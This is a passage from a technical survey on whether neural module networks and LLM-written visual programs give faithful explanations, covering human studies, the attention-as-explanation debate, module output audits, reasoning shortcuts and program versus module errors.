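| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

Workers clearly found the modular networks easier to follow. Part of the difference may come from display length, since MAC always took 12 steps and Stack-NMN took fewer on average.

The results on forward prediction are much weaker. Only the version without expert layouts did better than chance by more than the margin of error. Its lead over MAC is 6 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, so the study doesn't establish that modules made failures easier to detect. The examples also differed between networks, and MAC's few failures on CLEVR may be harder to spot.

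Workers detected failures least often in the version they rated clearest, although this difference is also within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained to imitate expert layouts may produce an intuitive layout that "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". If so, training on expert layouts made the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

### What predicting a network's success can show

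Hu and colleagues had no group that saw only the picture and the question, so they couldn't tell how well people would have done without the explanation. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) included such a group in a study of a different network. People judged that network's success correctly 57.18% of the time with no explanation and 56.87% with attention maps. Some of the 62.5% for Stack-NMN may likewise come from people's sense of which questions are hard.

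Ray and colleagues also found why the maps didn't help. People expected a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but the network attended to relevant parts almost as much when it was wrong. The average correlation between its attention and that of people answering the same questions was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones.

They then trained a second component to predict the network's failures and showed people which parts of the picture this prediction depended on. With these "error maps" added, people's judgements improved by 30%. The error maps explain the second component's prediction, so this improvement doesn't show whether the attention maps are faithful. This is a real example of the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated with random words and punctuation marks.

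People can even predict a network's exact answers without knowing how it works. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 workers predicted either whether a network would answer correctly or what it would answer. Attention maps and two other kinds of explanation made no significant difference, but fifty practice examples with feedback raised the share of correctly predicted answers from 21% to 51%. Workers had learned patterns in the network's answers, such as "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

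Successful prediction is therefore evidence of behavioural faithfulness at most. When people's predictions differ from the network's answers, the layout may not match the network's behaviour, or people may have misread it. A test of explanatory faithfulness would have to change an intermediate output, such as the cube's map, and check whether the answer changes as the layout implies.

### The dispute over attention weights

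Module weights and attention weights have the same mathematical form, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. These networks compute a vector for each word, called a hidden state, and blend the hidden states using attention weights. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different output.

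Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a measure based on gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace than spread-out ones.

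Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder lowered the correlation, because it mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state, so the hidden state for "was" can carry information about "waste". When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive.

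Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections. First, a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand for one text doesn't show that any trained network would produce the replacements. Second, finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false, because attention may provide one explanation among several.

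They proposed four tests:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so those datasets couldn't settle the question.
- They retrained the network from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway.
- They gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.
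- They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text. On the diabetes task, weights from such a network gave the simpler model a score of only 0.503.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention gives meaningful information about which words matter, but they agreed that researchers shouldn't treat it as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that different sets of attention weights can produce the same output.

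Later work showed that the answer depends on the network. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) introduced a test that sets some weights to zero, rescales the others to sum to one, and checks whether the decision changes. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) applied this test to networks whose hidden states were trained to differ more from each other. Removing the states with the highest weights changed these networks' decisions much sooner than those of an ordinary recurrent network.

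Others questioned whether attention should be used as an explanation at all. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) picked tasks on which attention does agree with other importance measures, and still concluded from experiments with people that it doesn't work as an explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that researchers have since moved from looking at attention to switching off parts of the network that compute it. They warn that this can mislead too, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one seems harmless.

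### What this means for soft layouts

Stack-NMN's word weights have the weakness that Jain and Wallace identified. The instruction *c*ₜ blends hidden states from a recurrent encoder, so a weight on "right" can also bring in information about "cube". *Learning to Reason* blended plain word vectors, which carry no information about the rest of the question.

The module weights are probably more trustworthy. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" may leave the network with much the same information, but replacing transform with find changes the operation, which is a reason to expect different module weights to change the answer. Researchers could test this by removing the top module and rescaling the other weights, or by training a second network to give the same answers with layouts as different as possible. If the answers rarely changed, or if such a network were easy to train, the layout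 would be a poor explanation. Hu and colleagues tried only the forced hard layout.

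## An audit of module outputs, and why training does not fix what a module means

The studies in the previous section asked people to judge explanations or predict a network's success. Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness directly. People marked the correct output of every module for 536 image examples and 215 text examples, and the researchers compared these annotations with the outputs of trained networks. Networks trained on final answers matched the annotations poorly, including one that answered almost as accurately as an undivided network. Later theoretical work on related systems examines when training on correct answers can determine what a module's name means.

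### How the audit worked

The image examples came from NLVR2, in which a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The network used LXMERT, a large pretrained model for images and text, and an object detector that proposed 36 boxes per photograph. Modules such as find, filter and relocate gave each box a probability. The text examples came from DROP, a set of questions about passages. Answering them often requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. For these examples, the network used BERT, a pretrained language model, and modules such as find gave the words of the passage attention weights that summed to one.

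For the audit, the researchers supplied the correct programs, so a badly chosen layout couldn't count against the modules.

On images, a proposed box matches an annotated box if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an annotated box, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that match a selected one. The faithfulness score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

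F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person has marked two dogs, and the find module selects two overlapping boxes on the first dog, one box on a cat and nothing on the second dog. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is about 0.57. Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for each example and averaged the scores. Even a perfect module could score at most 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

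On text, the annotations are spans, meaning stretches of consecutive words. The score adds up the attention *p*ⱼ on the words *j* of each correct span *i*, takes the negative logarithm and sums over the spans:

I = −Σᵢ log(Σⱼ pⱼ)

Lower scores are better. If a passage describes two touchdowns and find[touchdown] puts 0.5 of its attention on one description and 0.25 on the other, the score is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 with natural logarithms. Because the attention has to sum to one, the best possible score for this step is 1.39, with 0.5 on each description. Steps with more correct spans therefore tend to get worse scores even when the module works correctly.

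### Failures and remedies on images

The networks in the audit differed in their count modules and in two further remedies, which the table calls isolated words and box labels:

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness F1, all modules | F1 of find | F1 of filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided (LXMERT) | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Adding count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
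| Graph count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph count, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph count, box labels | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

One failure is familiar from the dog example: find takes over filter's work. With invented numbers, two divisions of labour for count(filter[black](find[dogs])) might look like this:

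| Module output | black dog | white dog | black cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find, as intended | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| filter, as intended | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| find, doing both steps | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| filter, changing nothing | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.01 |

The total is the same, so the loss is the same, and gradient descent does not favor the first division. Unlike module collapse in learned routing, this failure leaves the layout correct, but one module does the work of two steps.

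Other sentences may not expose the problem, because find can behave differently in different sentences if it can tell them apart. It can mark only black dogs when the sentence mentions "black dogs" and still mark every dog for "There are two dogs," where marking only the black ones would give wrong answers. Pretrained language models make this easy because each word's vector draws on the whole sentence, as with Stack-NMN's instructions, so the vector for "dogs" in "black dogs" can also represent "black". In one of the audit's examples, find[llamas] failed to select any llama, presumably because the sentence also contained "eating" and find was in effect searching for llamas that were eating.

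The remedy is to blank out every word that the module isn't attending to, and only then have LXMERT compute the vectors. The find module then gets "dogs" without its context. This raised the faithfulness score from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

The count module caused a larger problem. The flexible version, modelled on the one in *Learning to Reason*, combines the visual features of all the boxes, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through small trained networks. LXMERT has already combined these features with the sentence, so they may contain enough information to estimate the count regardless of what find and filter output. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but count still produced the correct number, three. When count can correct for bad inputs, training does little to make the earlier modules produce good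 ones.

The adding version has no parameters and uses only the probabilities, so training can correct a wrong total only by changing the outputs of find and filter. Using this version raised the faithfulness score from 0.11 to 0.28. But adding is a crude way to count, since twenty boxes with probabilities of 0.05 add up to one object, and two overlapping boxes on the same dog add up to two. Graph count, a design from 2018, has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes without using their visual features. It was as faithful as adding and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

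The remaining remedy is to supervise intermediate outputs directly. Before the main training, the researchers trained find and filter on questions with annotated objects, such as "Are there any red cars?", from GQA, another visual question-answering dataset. Boxes that closely matched the right objects got positive labels, and boxes with little overlap got negative ones. For a positive box, the loss is the negative logarithm of the module's probability. In the example above, a positive label on the white dog would give the find module that does both steps a loss of 3.22, compared with 0.11 for the intended one, so the two divisions of labour would no longer be equally good. Some systems go further and train each module separately on its own task.

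Combining both remedies with graph count gave the best faithfulness score, 0.47, but this is still only about half the ceiling. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than in the flexible version. Relocate's faithfulness score fell from 0.27 in the flexible version to 0.21.

Some of the remaining gap comes from hard examples and the scoring rule. Find scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 for safety pins. Relocate often had to mark small objects such as tongues, and people found it hard to draw boxes around water or grass. Some of the supplied programs were also needlessly complicated. Subramanian and colleagues therefore tried three other ways of scoring. One penalised a selected box only if it didn't overlap any annotated box, which raised the score of the network with the combined remedies from 0.47 to 0.62. Across the three alternatives, that network scored between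 0.38 and 0.62, and the flexible version between 0.11 and 0.39. How faithful the modules appear depends heavily on the scoring rule, but the combined remedies came first and the flexible version last every time.

### Failures and remedies on text

The text networks had a module that could bypass all the others. Some DROP questions don't fit any combination of the available modules, so the researchers added extract-answer, which picks the answer directly from the passage. If the program consists of this module alone, there are no steps to read. The other modules also get no training from that question, and the shared BERT encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing extract-answer improved faithfulness but made the answers worse:

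| Text network | Answer score (F1, higher is better) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Example programs, supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

With only example programs for 4,000 training questions, the modules weren't faithful and scored 11.2. Supervising the outputs of two modules, find-num and find-date, which pick out numbers and dates, improved the score to 6.5 without making the answers worse. Simple rules supplied guesses at the right outputs, so nobody had to label them by hand. Modules without labels of their own also improved, find from 13.7 to 7.6 and filter from 16.9 to 10.7. Subramanian and colleagues give no ceiling for text, so it is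 hard to know how close these modules came to doing their jobs properly.

A missing module can also distort the ones that remain. To find the longest touchdown, a program should run find[touchdown] and pass the result to find-max-num, which picks the largest number. Without find-max-num, find has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. In an example from a network without sorting modules, find missed a two-yard touchdown that it should have marked. Subramanian and colleagues report that removing the sorting and comparison modules made faithfulness significantly worse. The resulting score of 8.4 (lower is better) is worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the 11.2 of the network without supervised outputs. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than the example that a missing module distorts the others.

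### Whether faithful modules generalise better

On images, Subramanian and colleagues found that networks whose modules do their own jobs were no better at handling new combinations. The least faithful network tended to generalise best when they tested on programs longer than those in training, programs with more filter modules, and programs that combined two modules that had never occurred together.

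On text, they trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on questions about minimums and "less than", supplying the correct programs in both cases. The answer score was 32.3 without supervised module outputs and 78.3 with them. A plausible reason is that the old and new operations both depend on picking out the right numbers, which the extra supervision taught. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of greater faithfulness from that of the extra labels.

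### Audits since 2020

Later audits of module outputs against human annotations are hard to find. The clearest follow-up is *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021), which reused the DROP annotations and the text metric. It trained a module network on pairs of questions whose programs share a part, and penalised the network when the outputs of the shared part differed. For example, "How many touchdowns were there?" and "How long was the longest touchdown?" both use find[touchdown], so the module should mark the same words for both. This improved the faithfulness scores and raised the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5, without any labels for module outputs. A module could still make the same mistake in both questions, but each additional question makes this less likely.

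*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes how Liu and colleagues had earlier checked a network that marks regions of a picture. All its modules had outputs of the same shape, so they could feed any intermediate output into the final module and see which region it represented. Most modules did what their names implied, but one only prepared the input for later modules.

More recent work audits related systems. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks whether vision-language models' written steps match the picture, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps or a wrong answer through accurate ones. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) groups the neurons of trained networks into modules and compares the connections between them with a known graph of the correct computation. To decide what a module represents, the method compares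 how well it predicts an intermediate quantity with how well 200 random sets of the same number of neurons do. The modules have no preassigned labels, so the method tests for structure rather than label accuracy.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

The collapsed find module is an example of a more general problem that researchers have studied in neuro-symbolic predictors. In these systems, a neural network detects named properties of the input, called concepts, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. A concept detector corresponds roughly to a module such as find, and the rules correspond to a fixed layout of modules that need no training. Training usually supplies only the right answers.

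Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network swaps the two, outputting "red light" for a pedestrian and "pedestrian" for a red light. Every decision is still correct, because either concept leads to "stop". The training loss is as low as it would be with correct concepts, and more data of the same kind won't change that. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation lists a red light that isn't there.

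The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the detectors in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. When the network outputs "red light" for a pedestrian in the road, the ambulance follows its new rule and drives on. The rules are correct in both vehicles, so checking them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where the network fits the training answers as well as possible but its concepts don't match the real ones.

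### Counting the meanings that fit the answers

In the driving example there are four possible situations. The rules turn the detectors' output into an answer, and different outputs can give the same answer:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Right answer | Outputs that lead to this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | 1 |
| no | yes | stop | 3 |
| yes | no | stop | 3 |
| yes | yes | stop | 3 |

A "meaning" here is a rule α that assigns one detector output to each real situation. There are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. To match the training answers, a rule must output "neither" for the first row but can output any of the other three outputs for each remaining row. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 meanings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts, and another outputs "red light" alone in every situation where the car has to stop.

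In general, if β(*c*) is the answer that the rules derive from detector output *c*, the number of shortcuts is

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data] − 1.

The bracket equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct meaning. The sum includes every meaning the network can learn. The formula comes from the 2023 paper, except for the subtraction, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) add in their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The formula assumes that the network treats all pictures of the same situation alike.

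The formula also shows how much different remedies help. Applied to the driving example, with all four situations present in the training data, it gives these counts:

| Added to the training answers | Meanings left | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 |
| Both concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 | 8 |
| A requirement that different situations give different outputs | 6 | 5 |
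| A label for "pedestrian" in every situation | 4 | 3 |
| The right answers in emergencies too | 4 | 3 |
| Both concept labels for all three "stop" situations | 1 | 0 |
| Separate detectors, each seeing only its own kind of object | 1 | 0 |

Requiring different outputs for different situations leaves only five shortcuts, but one of them is the dangerous swap. Training the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts can encourage such differences, but it would not prevent the swap either.

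Labelling pedestrians leaves three shortcuts, but they affect only whether the network also outputs "red light" when a pedestrian is present, so the ambulance would still stop for every pedestrian. Training on the answers in emergencies has the same effect without concept labels. In an emergency the right answer depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so the network has to detect pedestrians correctly. This works because both tasks use the same detectors.

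Separate detectors remove the swap because the red-light detector never receives an image of a pedestrian. However, locating the lights and pedestrians in the picture first requires annotated boxes or another model that may make mistakes. Separation also isn't always enough. If the answer is whether two binary digits differ, a network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout gets every answer right, even if it processes each digit separately. One labelled digit would rule this out if the same detector reads both digits.

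The rules are fixed in all these counts, but most module networks also learn the steps that follow find and filter. The overview calls the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the learned rules or both are wrong but the answers are right. These can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts, and labelling the concepts doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right rules. Similarly, the adding version of the count module in the audit is a fixed rule, while the flexible version can learn to interpret almost any output of find. This difference may help explain their respective faithfulness scores of 0.28 and 0.11, though the proofs concern simpler systems than these networks.

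### How often networks learn the wrong meaning

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They trained until they had 30 networks of each kind that gave nearly perfect answers. Between 82.9% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut. When the networks processed each digit separately, none did.

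Separate processing stopped working when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Logic Tensor Networks, one of the three kinds of predictor, reached an F1 of 98.1% on the sums but only 0.3% on the digits. With some concept labels added, the score for the digits was still only 0.2%. A penalty that encouraged the network to use all the digits raised it to 53.9%, but the score for the sums fell to 81.9%. Using the labels and the penalty together gave more than 98% on both. On another kind of predictor, the same combination raised the score for the digits only to 41.5%, so a remedy that works for one system may not work for another.

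Training on a second task can be more effective. On a small set of digit pairs, networks that learned only sums had digit scores of about zero, those that learned only products scored between 37.6% and 78.1%, and those that learned both scored at least 98.3%. The overview shows that adding examples can have a similar effect. If a network learns only that a "4" and a "5" make 9 and a "3" and a "2" make 5, several readings of the digits fit. Adding "5" + "5" = 10 and "5" + "3" = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

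Marconato and colleagues also used frames from real driving, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog, a predictor whose outputs always obey the rules, gave these results:

| Training | F1 for actions (%) | F1 for concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using too few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
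| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels helped most, but they lowered the action score by about three points. The labels were sometimes wrong. In many frames where turning left was the correct action, the annotations listed the necessary concepts as absent, and all versions of the network learned to do the same. A concept score of 61.7% is also far too low to rely on the explanation of a single decision.

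### Checking whether the meaning is determined

Engineers can sometimes check for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) check whether more than one way of assigning concepts to the network's outputs satisfies all the rules. In their simplest example, the network has to assign the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outputs, using each number once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments work. Labeling the second output 1 also determines the third, which leaves two assignments, and a label for either the first or last output determines the rest.

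Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules can determine the meanings only if swapping any two concepts would change some answer. This condition is not sufficient. Suppose a dial has three positions and the answers depend only on the number of clockwise steps from one position to another. Swapping two labels changes some answers, but moving all three labels one step round changes none. The paper gives one algorithm that finds every alternative meaning and another that adds constraints until only the intended meaning remains. Finding one alternative proves that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly rule out all alternatives for every set of rules.

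These checks need explicit rules and a known list of concepts, so they don't transfer directly to a module network with learned steps. Even where they apply, the outcome of training also depends on how the rules and the network are connected, which Takemura and Inoue (2026) found plays a critical role in reducing shortcuts (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*).

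If shortcuts remain, it helps to know which concepts they affect. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a method called bears, which trains five to ten detectors on the same answers and encourages them to learn different meanings. If half of them output "pedestrian" for a picture of a pedestrian and the other half "red light", the average probability of each label is 0.5, so users know not to trust either label. All of the detectors may still agree on green lights, because the answers constrain that concept more. Annotators can then concentrate on the concepts on which the detectors disagree.

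A single network often can't represent this uncertainty, because most predictors treat the concepts as independent. In the task with two binary digits, suppose the picture shows "1" and "0" and the network can't determine their order. It should give each order a probability of 0.5. But if it treats the digits as independent and gives each a 0.5 chance of being 1, it also gives "1, 1" a probability of 0.25, which leads to the wrong answer. Training on answers therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one order, whether or not that order is right.

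Researchers could apply the same idea to module networks by training several on the same questions and comparing the outputs of their find modules, which needs no annotations. Disagreement among equally accurate networks would suggest that the answers don't determine what find means. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

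## Layouts written as programs by language models

The modules in the audit came to behave differently from what their names suggest because they were trained together, from final answers alone. VisProg and ViperGPT, two systems presented at computer vision conferences in 2023, avoid joint training. For each question, a language model writes a short program that calls vision models other researchers had already trained separately. The program is a hard, dynamic layout, and the vision models are its modules. Some steps, such as division, are ordinary code that needs no training.

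### From question to program

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built VisProg around GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3 receives up to 24 example questions with their programs, then a new question without its picture, and continues the pattern by writing a new program. The program can use 20 modules, including an object detector, a network that answers questions about a picture, and plain code for cropping and arithmetic. An interpreter runs the program line by line, stores each result under a name so that later lines can use it, and collects the inputs and outputs of every step into an illustrated record.

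*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex received a description of each available function and some examples, but not the code inside the functions. It wrote unrestricted Python, so its programs could also contain loops, conditions and sorting.

One of their examples is a picture of children and muffins with the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" With shortened names, the program is:

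```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

Running it gives these values:

| Call | What computes it | Returned value |
|---|---|---|
| find("muffin") | GLIP, an object detector | 8 boxes |
| find("kid") | GLIP | 2 boxes |
| len(muffins), len(kids) | Python | 8 and 2 |
| 8 // 2 | Python | 4 |

The // sign divides and drops any remainder. If GLIP missed a muffin, the program would compute the wrong answer, 7 // 2 = 3, and anyone who looked at the boxes could see why. But if GLIP labeled a bun as a ninth muffin, the program would still compute the right answer, 9 // 2 = 4. The program Codex wrote also treats "fair" as meaning an equal number of whole muffins, and it doesn't include a reason for that interpretation.

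### What the design guarantees

GLIP was trained to find objects before it was used in programs, so find("muffin") has the same meaning in every program that calls it. It receives only the word "muffin" and can't use "kid" or "fair" from the rest of the question. The networks in the audit needed a special remedy to achieve this. The values that pass between steps are boxes, numbers and short texts, which people can inspect.

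The program also computes the answer, so changing the number of children from two to four would make the last line return 2. Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the connections between steps, which Madsen and colleagues would call causal faithfulness. Semantic faithfulness, in this case whether the eight boxes contain muffins, still depends on GLIP.

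The layout doesn't explain what happens inside a call, even when that call does most of the reasoning. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a VisProg program for a question about the material of a large door. The program locates the door, crops the picture, and passes the crop and the question to a question-answering network. The network gave "glass" a probability of 0.318 and "wood" 0.317. VisProg keeps only the top answer, so the program returned "glass", which was wrong, and its stored result didn't show that the two answers were nearly tied. A program that passed the whole picture and the question straight to the network would have a layout of one step, like the extract-answer module in the audit.

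### Program errors and module errors

A program error is a mistake in the layout. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that had to check whether all the skiers in a picture wore jackets of the same colour. The modules returned two different colours, but the last line still returned "yes".

A module error occurs when a model called by the program returns a wrong result. Wan and colleagues describe a program that had to determine whether a picture contained a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program correctly cropped each object and used a question-answering network to check whether the object was plastic. The laptop was plastic, but the network gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the final answer was wrong.

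A reader can often spot a program error from the code alone, but usually needs the picture to find a module error. *Visual Program Distillation* (2024) points out that even a correct program can't recover from a vision model's mistake. If a program needs three independent calls that are each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

### Right answers from wrong programs

A wrong program can still give the right answer. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* that 33% of right answers came from incorrect programs. The abstract of the conference version, *ViUniT*, gives the same figure.

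The abstract is probably right, although the introduction of the 2024 version seems to contradict it by describing only 33% of the programs as correct. The introduction also equates 70% of the incorrect programs with 23% of all programs, which works if 33% were incorrect (0.70 × 33 ≈ 23) but not if 67% were (0.70 × 67 ≈ 47).

The paper later gives a lower figure. Two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs that had given correct answers and found 77% fully correct, which leaves 23% with some fault. With samples of 100, both figures have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The true share of these programs with a fault is probably around a quarter or a third. The introduction's sample came from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, so the share may be lower for stronger models.

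The share of wrong programs also depends on the kind of answer. Wu and colleagues collected programs whose results matched the known answers and checked 100 from each of four datasets by hand. Of these programs, 13% were wrong for counting questions, 16% for GQA, 19% for locating objects and 40% for NLVR2, where the answer is only true or false.

Chance probably explains much of this difference. Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct and always give the right answer, while the other 30 are wrong and answer at random. With two possible answers, about 15 of the wrong programs still give the right answer, so they produce 15 of the 85 right answers (18%). With ten equally likely answers, they produce about 3 of 73 (4%). Many high-stakes predictions, such as whether to refer a patient, are also yes-or-no, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the programs making them are sound.

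Panagopoulou and colleagues look for faulty programs with unit tests, which are test cases with known answers. A language model uses the question to write descriptions of possible pictures, each with the expected answer. An image generator then draws the pictures. For the question about skiers, one picture might show two red jackets, and another might show one red and one blue. A program that always returns "yes" would fail the second test.

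When the researchers generated five programs per question and kept the one that did best on five such tests, accuracy was on average 11.4 percentage points higher than with a single program. Among the programs that answered correctly, the share that was fully correct rose from 77% to 86%. However, human judges found only 75% of the tests correct, and a sound program can fail a faulty test. The most common fault was that the generated picture lacked an object.

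### Why studies disagree about the source of errors

Wu and colleagues examined 100 predictions from each of three datasets and attributed 58% of the errors to the programs (49% to 62% across datasets). Wan and colleagues also examined 100 examples from each of three datasets, but found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs.

One likely reason is that different models wrote the programs. Wu and colleagues mainly used CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, while Wan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer model. The original VisProg results support this explanation. When GPT-3 wrote the programs, incorrect programs were the leading source of error on GQA and affected 16% of the examples. Wan and colleagues used the same kind of program, written by a stronger model, and found few such errors.

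Wu and colleagues followed ViperGPT and allowed unrestricted Python, while the programs in the other study used at most five operations, which locate an object, crop the picture, ask a question, combine the answers and return the result. Restricting the operations leaves less room for faulty logic in the program. It can also cause more errors to be attributed to the modules, because when a program passes most of a question to one network, a reasoning mistake inside that network counts as a module error.

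The task matters too. Both studies used GQA and NLVR2, but their third datasets differed. Even within the original VisProg, the balance varied by task. On NLVR2, Gupta and Kembhavi estimated that a better question-answering network could improve performance by up to 24%. Since no study changed only one of these factors, it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Using the visible steps to repair the system

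Wu and colleagues trained a model called a critic to decide whether a program was correct and to locate any error. Across six datasets, it was right 66.5% of the time on average when it saw only the program, and 74.1% when it also saw how each line changed the stored values. This is better evidence that visible steps are useful than the human study of Stack-NMN provided. A second model repaired only about 31% of the incorrect programs, with or without the values. The critic also reads only text, so it can notice that two jacket colours don't fit the answer "yes", but it can't check those colours against the picture.

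Wan and colleagues instead improved the vision models by training them on final answers. An ordinary VisProg program blocks gradient descent because it keeps only the most likely answer at each step. During training, they therefore kept the probabilities. If *p*₁ is the probability that the laptop is plastic and *p*₂ the probability that the chair is, the probability that at least one is plastic is

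P(yes) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This formula treats the two answers as independent given the picture. With 0.30 for the laptop and an invented 0.40 for the chair, the result is 1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.58. An ordinary program would turn both probabilities into "no" and return "no". The formula is also differentiable, so training can adjust the networks that produce *p*₁ and *p*₂. On GQA, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% with one question-answering network, and on NLVR2 it rose from 73.6% to 81.2%. After training, the system went back to running ordinary programs.

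Training on final answers can also bring back the problem that training modules separately avoided. In this example, raising the chair's probability, *p*₂, by 0.01 increases P(yes) by 0.007, while the same rise in the laptop's probability, *p*₁, increases it by 0.006. If the laptop is plastic and the chair is wooden, training on the correct answer still pushes the chair's probability up, slightly more strongly than the laptop's. Other training questions may correct this.

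### Two systems from late 2026

*VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) uses one program for a whole family of tasks, such as a certain kind of maze, instead of writing a new layout for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, writes the program, runs it on training pictures with known answers, and revises it using the errors and intermediate values. The finished program then stays fixed, although it can contain several internal routes.

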